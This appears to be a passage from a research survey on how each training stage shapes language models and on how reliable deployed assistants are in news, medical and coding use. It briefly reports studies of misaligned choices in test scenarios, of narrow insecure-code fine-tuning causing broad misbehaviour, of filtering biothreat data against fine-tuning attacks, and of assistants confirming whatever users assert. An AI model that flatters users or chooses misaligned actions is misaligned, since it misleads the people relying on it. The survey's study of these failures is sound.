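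The models had only 124 million weights. After further fine-tuning on language classification tasks, they performed about as well as models with ordinary pretraining. Classification results don't show whether the models still avoided offensive text, though. None of the scorers measured whether text was true. A scorer would need the information that Quennell came from Whitby to mark a sentence placing him in Hull as "bad".

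### Removing and adding text

Deleting unwanted text is simpler than labelling it. In the experiments by Korbak and colleagues, deletion worked well but reduced general ability more than any other method on two of the three tasks. A narrower filter may avoid this loss. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed documents related to biological weapons and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. These models scored much lower on tests of that subject than models trained on unfiltered text, and did as well on unrelated tests.

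The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models whose safeguards came from post-training. So knowledge left out of pretraining is slow to add later, which fits the other evidence about facts. However, filtering doesn't protect against a dangerous document in the prompt, because the model can still use the information in it.

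In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues (2026) instead added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well or badly to the pretraining text of models with 6.9 billion weights. In test scenarios, extra documents about good behaviour lowered the rate of misaligned choices, meaning choices that developers would not want, from 45 to 9 per cent. Extra documents about bad behaviour raised it. Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, made these differences smaller but didn't remove them.

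### PretrainRL

*PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) addresses factual errors, many of which it attributes to common facts crowding out rare ones. If the training text mentions red shoes from one brand a thousand times as often as blue shoes from another, a model may learn that shoes are red. Similarly, it may learn that English craftsmen come from Hull.

Their method collects a base model's most common wrong answers to each type of question. It then uses DPO to make those answers less likely relative to the right one, while continuing to train the model on the right answer by ordinary text prediction. On PopQA, a set of short questions often about obscure subjects, Qwen3-4B initially answered 13.1 per cent correctly. DPO alone lowered this to 9.7 per cent, text prediction alone raised it to 30.0, and the combination raised it to 37.7.

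These gains probably don't reflect better knowledge in general. The training data included about 13,000 PopQA questions with their answers, nearly the whole set, and the paper's main text doesn't describe separate test questions. The scores seem to measure how well the model learned answers it had been given. The method's name is misleading, since the training started from finished base models. The training lowered the score on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, from 71.8 to 66.1, though the MMLU score barely changed.

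Liu and colleagues argue that post-training makes a model's knowledge more rigid, so corrections should come first. Their comparison supports this only weakly, since the base model gained 24.6 points on PopQA and a version already trained to follow instructions gained 22.5. They don't report testing whether the corrected answers survive later fine-tuning.

### Mid-training as preparation

Developers choose the text for mid-training with the later stages in mind. One purpose is to make the model succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to work, since a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, fewer than 1 in 100 groups of eight attempts will contain a success. If mid-training raises the success rate to 5 per cent, about 34 in 100 groups will.

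The combined examples in Qu's experiment with digit strings had this effect on a small scale, although the models learned from them through SFT. Qu also summarises research on mid-training. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) varied pretraining, mid-training and reinforcement learning together in controlled reasoning tasks, and found that using part of a fixed computing budget for mid-training helped the gains from reinforcement learning carry over substantially better to other problems. Gandhi and colleagues (2025) found that models improved less under reinforcement learning if they lacked habits such as checking a result, going back after a mistake and setting intermediate goals. Continued pretraining on text rich in these habits allowed a model that had stopped improving to improve further.

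Kang and colleagues (2025) found that models with better scores after supervised fine-tuning sometimes ended up worse after identical reinforcement learning. Whether a model could solve problems within many attempts predicted its final performance better than those scores did. A developer who chooses mid-training data only by test scores from before reinforcement learning may therefore choose badly.

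Mid-training also makes it harder to tell what pretraining contributes. Researchers who start their experiments from a "base model" often credit pretraining with abilities that may come from mid-training, as Olmo 3's large gain in mathematics did.

### What each stage determines

The experiments in the table used different models and measures, so readers can use the numbers to see the direction of an effect within a cell, but not to compare columns. The middle column includes any continued training on text prediction after the main part of pretraining.

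| Quality | Pretraining | Mid-training or continued pretraining | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored facts | Kandpal and colleagues: accuracy fell without the relevant documents | Liu and colleagues: PopQA rose from 13 to 30 per cent, apparently on trained questions | Gekhman and colleagues: the model learned new facts slowly and got worse on others |
| Skills | Ettinger and colleagues: mathematics average of 48.4 | Ettinger and colleagues: the same average rose to 69.7 | Yue and colleagues: 10 to 28 per cent solved in one attempt, but 69 to 64 in 256 |
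| Style | Korbak and colleagues: markers reduced style faults in code | Ettinger and colleagues: the model began printing chat markers | Zhou and colleagues: 1,000 examples taught an assistant's style |
| Values | Tice and colleagues: misaligned choices fell from 45 to 9 per cent | Korbak and colleagues: late markers reduced offensive text less than early ones | Betley and colleagues: narrow training on insecure code caused broad misbehaviour |
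| Willingness to answer | Evidence missing | Evidence missing | Becker and colleagues: refusals rose from 4 to 252 out of 500 |

The advantage of pretraining is clearest for stored facts. A model's values can shift at every stage of training, so good pretraining data doesn't protect it from bad fine-tuning data. The evidence is weakest on willingness to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining discourages abstention, but their argument is theoretical, and the experiments above don't test it.

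### How developers divide the computing effort

Post-training used to take a tiny share of the computing needed to train a model. In projects from 2022 that Korbak and colleagues cite, fine-tuning took 0.1 to 1.6 per cent of the training budget. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model gives a total of 2.788 million processor hours: 2.664 million for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model could handle, and 5,000, or about 0.2 per cent, for post-training.

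The share has since grown, mainly because of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that training R1, the reasoning model it built on V3's base model, had taken 147,000 hours, about 5 per cent of V3's total. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek put the post-training budget at more than 10 per cent of the cost of pretraining. In July 2025 xAI claimed to have run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of pretraining, but it didn't publish the hours. Most makers of the leading models of 2026 haven't released a comparable breakdown.

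Mid-training remains small by comparison. In Olmo 3 it used less than 2 per cent as much text as pretraining.

These shares are only a rough guide to effort. DeepSeek's total for V3 leaves out earlier research and trial runs, and its 5,000 hours of post-training don't include the time spent developing the R1 models that supplied some of the example answers. Processor time also doesn't measure how much a stage changes a model. Much of the time in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts, many of which lead to little or no change in the weights.

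### The case for later training

Later training is much cheaper to repeat than pretraining. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, pretraining V3 cost about $5.3 million and post-training about $10,000. The gap is smaller when a model undergoes long reinforcement learning, but a developer can still correct a bad set of example answers without repeating pretraining. Developers can also build several assistants from one base model, as with the Think and Instruct variants of Olmo 3.

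Errors in the pretraining text are harder to undo than errors in later training. If the filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed material that doctors need, the developers would have to retrain the model from scratch or restore the knowledge by further training. The filtered model's resistance to fine-tuning, which is useful against an attacker, would make that knowledge harder to restore. Retrieval could supply the missing documents, but only when the search finds them.

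Later training is also easier to tailor to what a model knows. Becker and colleagues matched their example answers to what the pretrained model knew. Developers couldn't have done this before pretraining, because whether a model should answer a question about Quennell depends on what it has learned about him.

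## How reliable are the finished assistants in use?

Most of the experiments so far change one stage of training and measure the effect. Tests of finished assistants can measure how often they fail, but can't trace the failures to a single training stage. A product such as ChatGPT combines the results of every training stage with a system prompt, often a search tool, and sometimes notes from earlier conversations, and its maker can change any of these without notice. If an assistant wrongly answers that Halvard Quennell was born in Hull, the model may never have stored the correct birthplace, later training may have taught it to guess, the search may have failed, or the user may have misspelled the name.

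### The same question many times

In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT whether each of 719 hypotheses from marketing and management articles was true or false. They sent each prompt ten times and counted an answer as right if it matched the article's finding. They tested GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and GPT-5 mini, a small version of GPT-5, in mid-2025. The table gives percentages, and the fourth row is calculated from the two above it.

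| Measure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 76.5 | 80.0 |
| Hypotheses judged rightly all ten times | 66.3 | 72.9 |
| Hypotheses judged wrongly all ten times | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| Hypotheses with a changing verdict | 19.8 | 13.2 |
| Right answers on unsupported hypotheses | 13.6 | 16.4 |

Random guessing would get half the answers right, so the researchers corrected for it:

(0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

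GPT-5 mini therefore covered 60 per cent of the distance between guessing and a perfect score, and even this figure overstates its ability. The model did very badly on hypotheses that the articles had failed to support, so it could have reached 80 per cent overall only if at least 76 per cent of the hypotheses were supported. A program that always answered "true" would then have scored at least 76 per cent. Cicek and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT tends to confirm whatever statement it receives.

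They also recommend asking a question several times to check an answer, but repetition would not reveal most of the errors. About 70 per cent of GPT-5 mini's wrong answers were on hypotheses it judged wrongly all ten times. Taking the majority verdict of the ten answers could have raised accuracy to about 82 per cent at most.

The test is hard, since even an expert can't always predict what a study found, and neither model was the best available in 2026. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, used more ordinary questions and newer products for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its first report on the reliability of assistants. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news account of the report, Full Fact asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The answers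 were usually right, and the assistants resisted well-established misinformation.

Some errors concerned facts that had changed. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. When asked when England last won a major football trophy, several assistants answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won its second European title. Information about later events can reach a released model only through its prompt, so the answers may have varied because an assistant searched on some days and relied on its weights on others.

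Gemini made a different kind of mistake when asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. It subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total of 14,526 up to 1 August and got 12,210. The subtraction is correct, but the result includes the arrivals on 1 August. A reader who saw only the answer would have had no reason to doubt it.

### Medical advice to the public

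An assistant can also have the information someone needs and still fail to help them. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this with 1,298 people in Britain. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

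The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches. Participants then chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered.

When the models received the whole scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3 per cent of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5 per cent of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2 per cent of the time. They did no better than the control group at choosing an action, and worse at naming a condition. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of the people using a model named one, about 47 per cent of the control group did.

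Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that the user's opening message left out important details in 16. The user supplied more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Across all the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition between 66 and 73 per cent of the time, well below their rate when given the full scenario.

Many participants also left the right condition out of their answer even though their assistant had mentioned it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34 per cent of these were correct. Of the conditions participants listed in their answers, 38.7 per cent were correct, so participants were hardly better than chance at picking the correct suggestions.

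The models also made mistakes of their own. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was told to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The usual tests did not predict these results. Models sometimes scored above 80 per cent on examination questions about the same conditions, while the people using them scored below 20 per cent in the scenarios. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, and they did well on different scenarios from real people.

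The study ran between August and October 2024, so its figures don't describe current assistants. Newer models may ask better questions, which would reduce the first loss. The participants were also paid £2.25 to act out an illness, and someone in real pain may describe it more fully or more confusedly. But the finding that exam scores poorly predict results with real users doesn't depend on how good the model is.

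In a *BMJ Open* audit, researchers put 50 health questions to five chatbots. They rated half of the answers as somewhat or highly problematic, according to LBC's *AI chatbots often ‘hallucinate’ and give inaccurate medical information, study says*. Houston (2026) reports in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* that a fifth of the answers were highly problematic. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition.

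This audit tested old models, so its results are a poor estimate of how often a 2026 assistant gives bad health advice. Some of the questions, such as which alternative therapies are better than chemotherapy, also invited bad answers. Such questions are useful for finding weaknesses, but they exaggerate the error rate in ordinary use.

### Questions about the news

The largest audit of assistants' answers about the news comes from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's material where possible. Journalists assessed 2,709 answers.

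EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reports that 45 per cent of the assistants' answers had at least one significant issue. These issues included poor sourcing as well as inaccuracy. Sourcing problems, such as a missing link or a link to a page that doesn't support the claim, affected 31 per cent of answers, and significant inaccuracies affected 20 per cent. Gemini's poor sourcing raised the total considerably. It had significant issues in 76 per cent of its answers, compared with 30 to 37 per cent for the other three assistants.

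Gemini was once asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. It presented a joke from a Radio France comedy programme as fact and linked to an unrelated video from a British newspaper.

The assistants did worst on stories that were changing quickly. Excluding sourcing problems, 47 per cent of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51 per cent in an earlier round, which the BBC ran alone, to 37 per cent in this one. The broadcasters have a stake in the result because assistants draw readers away from their sites. They also did not assess search engines or human summaries in the same way.

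No follow-up to the audit seems to have been published by July 2026, when the EBU was still basing its case on the October figures (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). Others have tested newer products, with mixed results. Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates chatbots, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, nearly 36 per cent of their answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The most polished answers, with the most impressive citations, were the most likely to contain hidden errors. However, Forum AI's own model graded the answers, so the results also depend on that model's accuracy. Full Fact (2026) found in August that several models repeated false claims circulating online,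 sometimes after it had published corrections.

The most favourable result comes from a test that compared chatbots with search engines. NPR, the American public broadcaster, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions based on foreign propaganda. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that the chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false claims. An assistant that makes many mistakes can therefore still be a better choice than a search engine for some questions.

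### What people gain from using them

Errors matter less when the user can check the work. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support workers who received suggested replies from a language model. With the suggestions, they resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average, and the least experienced gained most. The workers could edit or ignore any suggestion, and a customer whose problem persisted would usually complain.

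Clinicians may also be better placed than patients to use a model's advice. Korom and colleagues (2025) studied almost 40,000 visits to clinics in Nairobi, where a system based on GPT-4o reviewed clinicians' notes and alerted them to possible errors. Clinicians with the system made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI took part in the study, so the evidence isn't independent. But the design avoids some of the losses that Bean and colleagues found, because the model reads a professional's notes and the clinician can judge its alerts.

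MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and fix what doesn't work, and writing code faster doesn't speed up these tasks. Some of the extra activity may also have produced code that nobody needed.

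People can misjudge how much AI tools help them. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial in early 2025 in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed on a random half. They took 19 per cent longer with the tools but believed afterwards that the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. In a follow-up published in February 2026, programmers from the original group took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. METR warned that some programmers now refused to work without AI, which probably made the measured gain too small.

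### Long tasks

An assistant that writes and tests a program on its own has to get many steps right in a row. If each of 20 steps succeeds 98 per cent of the time, and failures are independent, the whole task succeeds with probability

0.98^20 ≈ 0.67

To succeed at a long task 95 per cent of the time, the assistant would need to get each step right about 99.7 per cent of the time, so reliability on long tasks lags behind ability on short ones. A model that gets 2 per cent of steps wrong looks nearly perfect on a test of single steps.

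Real failures aren't independent. One wrong assumption at the start can spoil everything after it, while a model that checks its work can recover. If the model notices half of its failed steps and retries each once, its chance of completing all 20 steps rises from 67 to about 81 per cent.

METR measures how long a task a model can complete, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. A model's 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If failures occurred at a constant rate during a task, the 80 per cent horizon would be about a third as long. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, were 59 minutes at 50 per cent and 15 minutes at 80 per cent. Its first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent and 27 minutes at 80 per cent. The 50 per cent horizon had grown almost fivefold, while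 the 80 per cent horizon had not quite doubled.

These estimates are rough, and the true value for the one of 4 hours 49 minutes could plausibly be under 2 hours or over 20. The gap may be closing. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), put the doubling time of METR's 80 per cent horizon at about four months. METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the test can no longer reliably measure the newest models.

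A horizon also doesn't show whether a model is consistent. A success rate of 50 per cent could mean that the model always completes half of the tasks and never the other half, or that it completes each one half the time. A user could learn to work with the first model but would have to check everything the second one did. To tell them apart, researchers have the model attempt each task several times and count how often all the attempts at a task succeed. The more common pass@k measure requires only one success.

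*τ-bench*, a 2024 test by Yao and colleagues, gave models the same simulated customer-service tasks several times. GPT-4o completed about 60 per cent of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but fewer than 25 per cent on all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been under 2 per cent (0.6^8), so the model was dependable on some tasks and erratic on many others. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on twelve measures, including consistency, robustness to small changes and the ability to predict failure. It found that reliability had improved only slightly, while accuracy had risen much more.

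### Easy questions and declined questions

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature* in 2024, Lexin Zhou and colleagues compared older and newer models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and questions about places, graded by how hard people find them. The larger and more heavily trained models gave more right answers, but they also declined far fewer questions, and many of the answers they gave instead were wrong. The models made errors even on the easiest questions, so users could not avoid errors by keeping to questions that looked easy. People who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones as right.

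Later models show only part of this pattern. In the BBC's first news audit, the assistants declined 3 per cent of the questions, and in the joint audit with the EBU they declined 17 out of 3,113, or 0.5 per cent. But Gemini 4 Argon's low hallucination rate shows that a leading model of 2026 can often decline a question when it lacks the answer, so size and training do not inevitably make models avoid fewer questions. Failures on easy questions have been more persistent. In Full Fact's test, assistants that could explain British asylum rules still sometimes quoted a weekly allowance of £8.86, which the government had replaced with £9.95 more than a year earlier.
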